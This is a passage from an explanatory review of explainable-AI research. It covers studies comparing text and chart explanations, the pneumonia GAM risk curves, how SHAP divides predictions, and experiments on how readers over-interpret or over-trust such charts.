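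The researchers showed Occlusion-1 explanations as charts to half the participants and as sentences to the other half. Everyone also saw charts made with SHAP, which calculates contributions differently. The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. They rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10, with these averages:

| Participants | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
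|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

The two Occlusion-1 columns have the same content, so they provide the fair comparison of text and chart. The public felt they understood the text better than the chart, by about one point (p = 0.030). The medical students rated the two almost equally. Neither group's trust differed significantly between the two.

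Rago and colleagues also tested whether people understood the explanations they had rated. Most could find the largest factor, with 72% of the public and 86% of the students naming it correctly for at least three of four patients. But when asked to choose what the percentages meant from four definitions, the public did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. The students did somewhat better on Occlusion-1, at about 39%, but were also near chance on SHAP. One of the wrong definitions was that a percentage is the feature's portion of the predicted risk. Anyone could have ruled that out by adding up Joyce's contributions, from either the chart or the text. Rago and colleagues pooled the two forms for this test, so it doesn't show which one people understood better.

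Delaunay found that the form of an explanation, whether words or pictures, had no effect on how well people thought they understood the model. Nyberg and colleagues asked about usability, a related judgement, and found that ratings were higher with an explanation than without one but differed little between forms. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average scores were 58 with words, 59 with pictures, 60 with both and 50 with neither. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding generated text to charts raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust.

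### Preference, trust and speed

Pictures do best when people are asked which version they prefer. *Visual or Textual* (Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a system that recommends videos to students based on concepts they have marked as not understood. All 54 participants used both a visual explanation, with coloured bands, word clouds and bar charts, and a verbal one with the same information. Of these, 46 preferred the visual explanation and six preferred the text.

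The ratings were much closer. Trust averaged 5.64 out of 7 with pictures and 5.28 with text, and satisfaction averaged 4.21 and 4.01 out of 5. Both differences were statistically significant. The scores for transparency, meaning how well people felt they understood why the system recommended something, were 3.94 and 3.85 out of 5, which was not a significant difference. But when asked which version gave a greater sense of transparency, 32 people chose the visual one and 11 chose the text. A direct choice counts a slight preference the same as a strong one, so it can make a small advantage look large.

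Ain and colleagues claim that the visual version produced more "appropriate trust", which means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Their experiment can't support this, because they measured trust with a questionnaire and never tested whether people could tell good recommendations from bad ones. A student who trusted every recommendation more, good or bad, would also score higher. Some participants trusted text more because it left less to interpret, and one said that words are "more trustable".

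Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, found a sharper contrast between which explanation people prefer and how well they understand it. They showed 66 people three explanations of a book recommendation: a sentence, a SHAP chart and a network linking books that had readers in common. The network was the most popular, with 29 people ranking it first, but people scored higher on "objective understanding" with the sentence (p = 0.046). How well people felt they understood the recommendation didn't differ significantly between the explanations.

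The name of that measure is misleading. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as that the system had recommended the book because it was similar to ones they had chosen. Those given the sentence had just read that the book was "similar" to three others, whereas the network also displayed shared readers, which gave people reason to think that other people's tastes mattered. A participant could therefore score lower by paying attention to the picture. The result shows that the two explanations left people with different beliefs, but it doesn't establish that text helped them understand the system.

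*Visual, textual or hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021) compared experts with lay users. The lay users preferred visual explanations but did better with text. Rago and colleagues, discussing the experiment, add that the lay users often misinterpreted the visual explanations. This is better evidence that people can prefer the form they understand less, and the clearest reason not to choose an explanation by asking people which one they want.

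Szymanski, Conati and colleagues tested text and charts together in a follow-up study, *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, with 262 people who used an app for chronic pain. Participants first saw a recommendation with either text or a chart, and then saw it with both. They strongly preferred the combination, but their ratings of the explanations stayed about the same, except for usefulness. People who enjoy effortful thinking tended to trust the single forms more. The combination always came second, so familiarity may have helped it. It also contained more information than either form alone, because the chart listed the themes in a person's answers, such as fear or frustration, while the text explained that negative emotions can make pain feel worse.

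There is less evidence about speed. Fourteen of Ain and colleagues' participants said that the visual version was quick to understand, and the researchers conclude that it led to faster decisions, but they report no times. Huysmans and colleagues did time people, and found that they were faster with decision tables than with tree diagrams. The claim that pictures communicate faster therefore rests mostly on people's own sense of how quickly they read.

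### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from comparisons that change more than the form of the explanation. In the cancer experiment, medical students rated the Occlusion-1 text 0.67 points higher than the SHAP chart, but they liked the Occlusion-1 chart just as much as the text, so the method of calculation may explain the difference. In the video system, both versions gave the same information, but the coloured bands were visible at once, while people with the verbal version had to press a button to see the similarity scores. Several participants praised the pictures because they didn't have to click.

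Readers' training also matters. In the Bayesian-network experiment, people's scores in the tutorial on reading their own kind of explanation predicted their later results better than their spatial skills did. This suggests that some of the apparent difference between forms comes from differences in practice. Expertise can also favour words. In the book experiment, the people who knew most about AI scored higher with the sentence than with the network. The researchers found no such difference among the non-experts, but there were only 11 of them, too few to conclude much.

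Small samples make all these differences harder to interpret. Delaunay had 20 people in each group and Nyberg and colleagues had about 31, so they could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either form. The public's small but significant preference for Occlusion-1 text over the chart could also be due to chance. It was one of 16 comparisons of ratings in that study, and at a threshold of 0.05, about one in 16 would be significant by chance even if form and method made no difference.

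The tasks may matter most, because pictures should help most when there are many values to search. Joyce's explanation had six factors and the sunscreen explanation had two paths, so readers had little to search in either form. The researchers also decided in advance what each explanation should convey and tested whether readers understood it. They did not test whether a picture can show readers something nobody could have described before seeing it, such as an unexpected dip in a risk curve.

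## Risk curves of a pneumonia model

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used hospital records to build a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. When they charted the model, they found several patterns they had not been looking for. Their charts belong to the first of the four kinds, showing an existing model, because the curves are the model's own parts.

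### How the curves make a prediction

The model is a generalized additive model (GAM), which has one curve for each feature and adds up their heights. If $p$ is the predicted probability of death and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the patient's features, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

The left side is the log-odds of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline that is the same for everyone, and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line. In a GAM the curves can bend, so predicted risk can be high for both very low and very high temperatures.

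Suppose the baseline is −2.0, a patient's age adds 0.7 and her asthma adds −0.3. The total is −1.6, and her predicted risk is $1/(1+e^{1.6})$, or about 17%. If she didn't have asthma, and not having it added nothing, the total would be −1.3 and her risk about 21%. For a patient whose other terms came to −4.0, the same −0.3 would lower the risk only from 1.8% to 1.3%. A reader can therefore see from the curves which feature counts more, but has to calculate how much it changes a patient's chance of dying.

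If the model consists only of these curves and a baseline, a drawing of the curves with the baseline value shows the whole model. Each curve depends on a single feature, so it fits on a flat chart. Anyone with a ruler could work out the prediction for any patient. *SeqMaestro* (2026) describes a model like this for genetic sequences, with ten curves, and notes that a figure of them "hides nothing".

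The drawback is that some patterns don't fit the formula. For example, a GAM can't learn to separate two classes that form an X when plotted. Both of its curves would be flat. They would depict the model accurately, but the model would be useless.

Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms for pairs of features, $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$. Their software fitted the single-feature curves first, then searched for pairs that explained some of the remaining error, and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Each pair appears as a grid, with one feature along each side and colour showing the pair's score. The grid for age and cancer shows the highest scores for the youngest cancer patients, though the age curve alone shows low risk for young patients.

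*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a paper on ground movement in earthquakes, gives an example in which a pair raises the probability from 44% to just over 50%. With a baseline of zero, the two curves contribute −0.36 and +0.13, and the pair adds 0.25, for a total of +0.02. (The paper prints the total as −0.02, apparently by mistake.) The grids are also the hardest part of the model to read precisely, because people judge colour less accurately than position.

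The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and Caruana and colleagues had room to print charts of 28. Their second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has over 4,000 terms. That is too many charts for anyone to study, however faithful each one is. For each of three patients, Caruana and colleagues drew only the six terms that added most to that patient's risk.

### Accuracy

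The pneumonia data covered 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and about 11% of the patients died. The researchers trained models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Logistic regression scored 0.843, a random forest 0.846, boosted trees 0.849, the model with only single-feature curves 0.854, and the model that also included pairs of features 0.858. In the readmission task, boosted trees and the model with pairs scored almost the same, at 0.7835 and 0.7833.

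So the readable model was no less accurate here, but black boxes had little opportunity to do better on the pneumonia data. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) had compared eight methods, including a neural network, on the same patients. When the methods classified the same share of patients as likely survivors, their error rates were within 1% of each other.

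### Why asthma looked protective

The curves showed a lower risk of dying for patients with asthma than for other patients, although doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls the doctors' best guess at the reason when the pattern first came up in the 1990s, which they had not tested. They thought that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner, and that hospitals probably admitted most of them at once, some straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

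An example with invented numbers shows why this pattern is dangerous. Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home, but intensive care reduces this to 8%, while 11% of other patients die under ordinary care. A model trained on hospital records will correctly predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. If the hospital then sends low-risk patients home, those with asthma will lose the intensive care that lowered their risk. The hospital needs to know patients' risk of dying at home, but the model predicts their risk under the care that past patients received.

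Caruana points out that the same prediction would suit an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will survive with the usual care. Whether the asthma curve is right therefore depends on what the model is used for, and even high accuracy on test patients cannot show whether the curve is right for a given use.

The 1990s project decided against using its neural networks on patients, although on one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers knew ways to correct the asthma problem in a network, but they worried that they could not tell what else it had learned.

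### Other oddities in the curves

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care.

The curve for heart rate was high at both ends but flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The researchers found no patients with a recorded heart rate in that range. The database used zero for both normal and missing values, so 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. The flat stretch therefore gave no information about heart rates between 40 and 120.

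The age curve was flat up to 50, rose steeply from 66 and levelled off around 90, with small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop above 100. Retirement at about 65 might explain the first jump, through changes in insurance or activity. The second might occur because doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the data. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) advises being suspicious of jumps at round numbers, which he thinks nearly always come from human behaviour or policy.

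To judge whether such details are real, a reader needs to know how much data supports them. Caruana and colleagues refitted the model on 100 resampled versions of the data and used the variation to draw error bars. Above age 90, the bars were wide enough to be consistent with no drop. Refitting is slow, and *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) derives a way to calculate the uncertainty without it for this type of model. Error bars don't show whether a feature causes the change in risk, however, and Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature would change the other curves because the features are correlated.

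### What the curves added to the rules

The asthma pattern is this work's most famous result, but it is weak evidence for the value of pictures because it first appeared as text. A program in the 1990s project learned rules from the data, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the program and gives examples of its rules, such as predicting high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60. Anyone can question a rule that short. The project's logistic regression also had a negative weight for asthma.

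A chart adds little to this, because asthma is either present or absent and its "curve" has only two heights. Caruana and colleagues accept that a single weight would be enough. They draw a graph anyway so that all features are shown the same way, because people intuitively read higher as riskier, and because some users are uncomfortable with numbers. They didn't test these reasons on readers.

Ambrosino and colleagues had even described the underlying problem in prose. They cautioned that their data contained only hospital patients, so any model built from it assumed that low-risk patients would do no worse at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma.

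According to Caruana, the researchers didn't notice that the rules had missed chest pain and heart disease until they saw the GAM. They could see the omission partly because the GAM had a term for every feature, while a rule learner keeps only a selection of useful rules. A printed list of weights for all the yes-or-no features would also have included chest pain.

The case for crediting pictures is stronger for the discoveries about age. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided age into ten ranges, including 64–68, 84–88, and 89 and over. Both jumps fall inside a range, and people over 100 are in the same range as people of 89, so a list of the weights for these ranges could not have revealed the details. A table of the heights of the GAM's curve at every age from 18 to 106 would contain them, but a reader would have to compare each of the 89 rows with its neighbours. A graph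 reduces this search, as Larkin and Simon's theory predicts.

The heart-rate gap is the best example of a graph drawing attention to something already explained in words. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana, explained in a note under a table that the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero. Yet in 2015, Caruana and his colleagues called the gap a surprising discovery and said the curve's odd shape had led them to it. This is still only a case history, since nobody gave one group of doctors the curves and another the same numbers in a table.

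### Average curves for black boxes

A black box has no curves of its own to draw. Partial dependence plots, such as the glucose curve, make a substitute from its average predictions. (SHAP charts get theirs from Shapley values, a different calculation.)

As with the crossing classes, the average can hide what the model does. Suppose a black box scores half of all patients at $2x$ and the other half at $-2x$, where $x$ is the dose of a drug. At a dose of 1 the scores are 2 and −2, and at a dose of 3 they are 6 and −6. The average is zero at both doses, so the plot is a flat line and the drug seems to have no effect, even though it changes every patient's score.

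*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed individual conditional expectation plots, which draw a separate line for each patient. In this example, half the lines would rise and half would fall. The partial dependence curve is the average of these lines, as *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) explains.

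In a GAM without pairwise terms, changing age from one value to another changes every patient's log-odds by the same amount. The individual lines are therefore parallel copies of the age curve, and averaging them loses nothing. Lines that cross or spread out are a sign that features interact. However, 14,199 lines would merge into a solid band, so a designer has to draw a sample or colour the lines by group, and to colour them she must already suspect which groups differ.

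### Editing the curves

People who find a dangerous curve in a GAM can change it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets users select part of a curve and flatten, smooth or delete it, or force it to keep rising. The program recalculates accuracy after each edit, shows which kinds of patients the edit affects, and keeps a history so that users can undo their edits.

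The researchers edited the same pneumonia model with a physician. They smoothed the rise in risk between ages 81 and 87, because the sudden jump at the end might have kept patients just below it from getting the care they needed. They raised the curve above age 100 to the level of slightly younger patients. This affected 28 people in a sample of 5,000, disproportionately women, and turned two correct predictions of survival into errors, so accuracy fell by 0.0004. They also set the effect of asthma to zero, though they acknowledged that it should perhaps be positive.

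Deleting the asthma curve after training is different from removing asthma from the data and retraining. Caruana argues that retraining this way doesn't solve the problem, probably because other features, such as wheezing, would pick up part of the pattern, where it would be harder to spot.

The accuracy display is a poor way to judge edits like the one for asthma, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care. Removing the pattern should make predictions for them less accurate, even if it makes decisions safer. Someone has to judge from outside knowledge which parts of a curve are wrong, and people disagree. Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to edit a loan model that rated applicants with almost no debt as less likely to repay than those with a little. Five found this sensible, since such applicants may have no experience with loans, but two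 of the five removed the pattern anyway. All seven gave the program the highest rating for enjoyment, though one worried that anybody could now draw in whatever relationship they wanted.

### Language models as readers

A language model can read a risk curve as a list of numbers. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) converted the curves of several GAMs into such lists and gave them to GPT-4 one at a time. It read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. It recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rose or only fell, but wrongly put 9 of 50 other curves in that group. Most of these 9 nearly met the definition. The older GPT-3.5 read only 3 of the 75 values correctly.

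GPT-4 pointed out that the pneumonia model's predicted risk fell at very high levels of creatinine, which usually indicate worse health. It suggested that this was because there were too few such patients or because they received more aggressive care. A clinician rated the answer accurate and potentially useful. However, the second suggestion is close to the published explanation for asthma, which may have been in GPT-4's training data.

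Bordt and colleagues used another model, of survival on the Titanic, to check whether GPT-4 was reading the curves or relying on memory. They swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4's description matched the swapped values, and it added that the result was counterintuitive.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one error, such as a reversed risk factor or an implausible step, in each of 24 models of stroke outcomes. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times without risk curves, and could only submit patient data and receive predictions. It found the error in 69 of 72 attempts, including every attempt on the six additive models. A script written for the purpose found all 24 errors.

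Liu and Yang's instructions named the three kinds of error, so they didn't test the harder task of noticing an anomaly that nobody has described, as with the heart-rate gap. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. It listed an average of 22.5 problems per audit of an additive model, most of whose curves are made of small steps. Across all the models, 60% of the reports that a program could check failed the check, usually because the step was real but too small to count.

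The unexpected relationships it found were even less reliable. It listed 601 in the eight models without planted errors, and only 11% held in patients from a later period, compared with 6% of relationships chosen at random. A doctor who sees a strange bump in a risk curve has the same reason to check it on new patients before believing it.

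## SHAP charts and what readers take from them

Feature attributions for a black box's predictions often come from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a method from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a fair way for players who win something together to divide the winnings. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides the prediction among them.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

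Suppose a model predicts house prices, in units of $10,000, from two features: size (A) and location (B). Without either feature, the prediction for a house is 10, the average for all houses. With only A it is 14, with only B it is 12, and with both it is 20. The full prediction is 10 points above the average, and SHAP has to divide those points between A and B.

How much a feature adds depends on whether it comes first or second. If A comes first, it adds 4 (from 10 to 14), and B then adds 6 (from 14 to 20). If B comes first, it adds 2 (from 10 to 12), and A then adds 8 (from 12 to 20). The Shapley value of a feature is the average of what it adds over all possible orders, so A gets (4 + 8)/2 = 6 and B gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4. The two values add up to 10, the full rise from 10 to 20.

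With $n$ features, let $v(S)$ be the prediction when the model has only the features in the set $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The square bracket is what feature $i$ adds when the features in $S$ are already there. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. In the two-feature example, both fractions are 1/2.

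Most models can't make a prediction with a feature missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other houses and averages the predictions. To cover every combination, it would have to do this for 4,096 sets of features in a model with 12 features, and for over a billion in one with 30. SHAP therefore compares only a sample of the sets, as Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*.

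A method like Occlusion-1, from the cancer experiment, would instead remove one feature at a time from the full prediction. A would get 20 − 12 = 8 and B would get 20 − 14 = 6. These add up to 14, more than the total to be divided, just as Joyce Acorn's six contributions added up to more than her total risk.

SHAP values also avoid a problem with the weights of linear models. Kovalerchuk and colleagues point out in *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* that these weights depend on the units of the features. If an analyst measures a length in metres instead of decimetres, its weight becomes ten times as large, though the objects are the same. A SHAP value is in the units of the prediction, so A contributes $60,000 whether the size of the house is recorded in square metres or square feet.

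### Four ways to draw the result

A bar chart of the SHAP values has one bar for each feature, starting from a common zero line. In the example, A's bar extends 6 units to the right and B's extends 4. A feature that lowered the prediction would have a bar extending left from zero.

A waterfall chart puts the same bars on a scale of prices. SHAP's usual version starts with the average at the bottom and adds the smallest contribution first. B's bar runs from 10 to 14, and A's bar, above it, runs from 14 to 20. The reader can see how the contributions add up to the prediction.

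A force plot lays the bars end to end in a single strip. Red bars, for features that raise the prediction, are on the left, and blue bars, for features that lower it, are on the right. They meet at the prediction. The example has only red bars, with A's next to the prediction of 20 and B's to the left of A's.

A beeswarm chart covers a whole dataset, with a row for each feature and a dot in each row for every house. A dot's horizontal position shows the feature's contribution to that house's prediction, and its colour shows the feature's value, usually from blue for low to red for high. Where many houses have similar contributions, the dots pile up and thicken the row.

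If the row for size has blue dots on the left and red dots on the right, the model generally predicts higher prices for larger houses. If the red dots are spread over a wide range, a large size adds much more to some predictions than to others, often because size interacts with another feature. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* notes that a reader of this chart has to take in importance, direction, magnitude and the density of the data at once. The chart also shows the feature's value by colour, which people judge poorly. A reader could see that size added $60,000 to a prediction, but could only guess whether the house had 150 or 180 square metres.

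### What the bars leave out

In the example, A alone raises the prediction by 4 and B alone raises it by 2, which makes 6. The other 4 of the 10 points appear only when the model has both features:

$$20-14-12+10=4$$

For instance, a large house might be worth much more in a good location than in a bad one. SHAP gives half of this interaction to each feature, so A's total of 6 consists of 4 from A alone and 2 from the interaction, while B's total of 4 consists of 2 from B alone and 2 from the interaction. The bar chart, waterfall chart and force plot show only the totals.

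As a result, very different models can produce the same chart. Each of these three has SHAP values of 6 for A and 4 for B:

| Features the model has | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 14 | 16 | 10 |
| B only | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| A and B | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Model 1 is the original example. In Model 2 the features don't interact. In Model 3, A has no effect by itself and B lowers the prediction by 2, yet both have positive bars because together they raise it by 10. An estate agent who saw the chart for Model 3 might wrongly conclude that the location was worth $40,000 whatever the size of the house.

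The waterfall chart makes this mistake easier because its bars look like a sequence of predictions. The chart reaches 14 after B's bar, but Model 1 predicts 12 with only B. The chart's steps come from averaging over both orders, so they needn't match what the model predicts at any stage.

A homeowner also can't learn from the bars how the predicted price would change if she changed a feature. Suppose a model predicts the highest prices for houses with seven rooms and lower prices for houses with more or fewer. A seven-room house will have a large positive bar for rooms, because SHAP compares it with the average house, but adding an eighth room would lower the predicted price. LIME, another attribution method, generates cases similar to the one being explained and fits a linear model to the original model's predictions for them. Its weights therefore estimate the effect of a small change.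 LIME's results often appear in the same kind of bar chart as SHAP's, so readers can't tell from the bars alone whether they show a comparison with the average or the effect of a small change.

### A test of three SHAP charts

Collaris and colleagues tested whether waterfall charts and force plots help people understand SHAP values better than plain bars do. They trained a model to predict house prices in Boston from 12 features, including the crime rate and the number of rooms. They recruited participants online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and 267 remained after attention checks. Each person saw two of the three chart types, for two different houses, and answered nine questions about each.

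Two basic questions were about which features contributed most. Four were about whether features raised or lowered the price, and three were about adding contributions, such as the combined effect of two features. The researchers expected the waterfall chart and force plot to do better, since they draw the addition for the reader. The percentages here are the chances of a correct answer for a typical participant, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model:

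| Question type | Bar chart | Waterfall chart | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Raising or lowering | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Adding contributions | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Overall, participants did no better with the waterfall chart than with the bar chart. Scores on the adding questions were seven points higher with the waterfall chart, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though these questions tested what the chart is supposed to make clear. On basic questions, participants did worse with the force plot and took longer to read it. They also rated it less informative.

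Practice may change these results a little. People who saw a waterfall chart second did slightly better on the harder questions than those who saw a bar chart second, and the force plot's disadvantage largely disappeared when people saw it second. The sample was slightly smaller than the 288 people the researchers calculated they needed to detect medium-sized differences, so they could easily have missed a small advantage for the waterfall chart.

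A second experiment, with 279 people, used a waterfall chart flipped to read from top to bottom and a force plot with its positive bars moved to the right. Neither change clearly improved scores. Across both experiments, participants who knew more about AI rated the charts as more informative but scored slightly lower.

Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts and advise against force plots. This is sensible advice for showing which features contributed most, but their questions tested how well people understood the SHAP values, which is not quite the same as understanding the model. One question asked for the smallest set of features that would put the price above a certain figure if the model considered them. Suppose the figure in the two-feature example is 15. Adding A's bar to the average gives 16, so A alone seems to be enough, but Model 1 predicts only 14 from A alone.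 If the researchers marked answers by adding up the bars, a participant could get full marks and still be wrong about the model.

### Reading more into a chart than it states

Another question in the same experiment was what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The right answer was "You cannot tell", because SHAP values don't contain this information. Yet 91% of participants said that the price would rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people used common sense, for example that more crime makes a house less attractive. Common sense is often a good guide to house prices, but the model might have learned something else, as the pneumonia model did when it predicted a lower risk for asthma patients.

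Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this kind of error more systematically. They showed 200 people in the UK four explanations of models that estimated the risk of a disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models were glass boxes (logistic regression for half the participants and a decision tree for the rest), so the researchers knew every explanation was accurate.

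The four explanations were a bar chart of how important each feature was to the whole model, a map of how one patient's prediction would change with two features, a counterfactual in text, and a display of the model itself. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, one statement about the bar chart was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would increase the predicted risk. This was impossible to infer because the bars showed how important these features were, but not the direction of their effects.

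| Explanation | Judged the stated information correctly | Recognised what they couldn't infer |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the study's regression coefficients. Picking one of the three answers at random would score 33% in each column. In the last column, participants did worse than that for everything except counterfactuals, because they thought they knew the answer. Those who drew an unsupported conclusion from the bar chart were also more confident than those who realised that they couldn't tell.

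Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easy to understand are also easy to over-interpret. Their experiment fits this idea but can't fully establish it, because the questions were different for each explanation. Participants may also have avoided the third option because they assumed that a questionnaire about an explanation would include only questions they could answer from it. The experiment doesn't show that words are safer than pictures either, because the counterfactual, the only explanation in plain text, also had different content from the others.

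SHAP bars show direction, so readers no longer have to guess whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. But a reader may take "size raised this prediction" to mean "a larger size would raise it further". Participants in the house-price experiment apparently made a similar mistake, though the bars they saw were not SHAP values.

Professional training doesn't necessarily prevent such errors. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, summarising earlier research, notes that practitioners can misunderstand visualizations and wrongly dismiss suspicious results. This defeats one of the main purposes of the charts. The gap in the pneumonia model's heart-rate curve was useful because the researchers went back to the data to find its cause. Someone who assumes that the chart and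 the model are right might instead invent a medical reason for the gap without checking the data.

### When understanding lowers trust

If people trust a model too much because they don't understand it, a better chart should make them trust a bad model less. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* tested this with a model that used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to recommend whether to give people loans. In its training data, 31% of men and 11% of women qualified for loans, so the model was more likely to recommend loans to men.

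The researchers divided 438 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, among six types of chart. Each person saw explanations for seven decisions. One of these compared a man and a woman who were the same on every other feature but received different recommendations. The six types included LIME's bar chart and SHAP's waterfall chart and force plot. ELI5 lists contributions in a coloured table, and Anchors gives a rule that is sufficient for the decision. The ceteris-paribus curves show how the prediction for one applicant would change with each feature, like a single line in an individual conditional expectation plot. The average total scores were:

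| Type of chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The two types with the lowest comprehension scores had the highest trust. Individual participants who understood more also tended to trust less, though the correlation was weak (−0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in trust). This is the opposite of the usual hope that people will trust a model more once they understand it.

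Perceived bias seems to explain the relationship between comprehension and trust. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplied together, these figures give a fall in trust of about 0.63 points per point of comprehension. Once the researchers took perceived bias into account, comprehension had no significant relationship with trust. Participants who understood the charts apparently noticed that the model was unfair and trusted it less for that reason.

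The force plot did nearly as well as the waterfall chart here, unlike in the house-price experiment. It showed only five features instead of 12, and participants had practised on a simpler model first, so either difference may have helped. The curves' low scores may partly reflect the comprehension questions, which asked which features pushed the decision which way and which had the most predictive power. SHAP and LIME show this directly, while readers of the curves have to work it out. The curves would have been the right chart for the house-price question that 91% of participants got wrong.

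To find out whether design causes these differences, the researchers changed the charts or the model in further experiments. Clearer charts raised comprehension and perceived bias and lowered trust. A fairer model raised trust. A redesign that made the bias less noticeable also raised trust slightly while comprehension stayed high, even though the model was just as unfair. A company that chose its charts by how much customers trusted the model could therefore end up with the ones that best concealed the model's faults.

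### Adding words to the charts

One remedy for charts that are hard to read correctly is to put an explanation in words next to them. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* tested this with 128 people and seven charts. The charts included a beeswarm chart about factory quality, a SHAP diagram of one patient's risk of death, LIME bars for heart-attack risk, and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol an image of each chart and details of the model behind it, then asked for an explanation of what the chart was, how to read it and what it meant in this case.

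Every participant saw all seven charts both with and without the text. Half saw the version with text first. They rated each chart from 1 to 5 on whether they understood how the model worked and whether they trusted its prediction:

| Average rating | Chart alone | Chart with text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 |

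The trust difference is calculated from unrounded averages. Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts with added text. The beeswarm had the lowest rating without text, at 3.11, and gained 0.41. It was about semiconductor manufacturing and kept the original feature names, so the chart type may not explain all of the difficulty. An earlier version of the experiment, with 63 people and text written by GPT-4o, produced similar gains.

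Ratings of understanding rose on average with the text, but not for every participant. About 56% gave higher ratings, 19% gave the same and 26% gave lower ones. The median participant's average rose by only 0.14 points, equivalent to rating one of the seven charts one point higher.

None of this shows that anyone understood the models better, because the researchers asked no questions with right and wrong answers. A participant who wrongly thought that a positive bar for rooms meant another room would raise the price could sincerely say she understood the model, and a fluent paragraph could make her more certain of it. The researchers mention that plausible text may create an illusion of understanding. In the loan experiment, people's ratings of their own comprehension correlated at only 0.33 with their actual scores.

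The time people spent on each page adds to this doubt. The text for the circuit board had nearly 200 words, which would take around 45 seconds to read at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute. Yet half the participants spent less than 15 seconds on the page, including the time they took to give their ratings. Unless the timer was faulty, most of them can't have read the whole text. Even so, this chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points. Some people may have found the one sentence they needed, but others may just have felt reassured that there was an explanation. In the earlier version, by contrast, people spent about twice as long on the pages with text.

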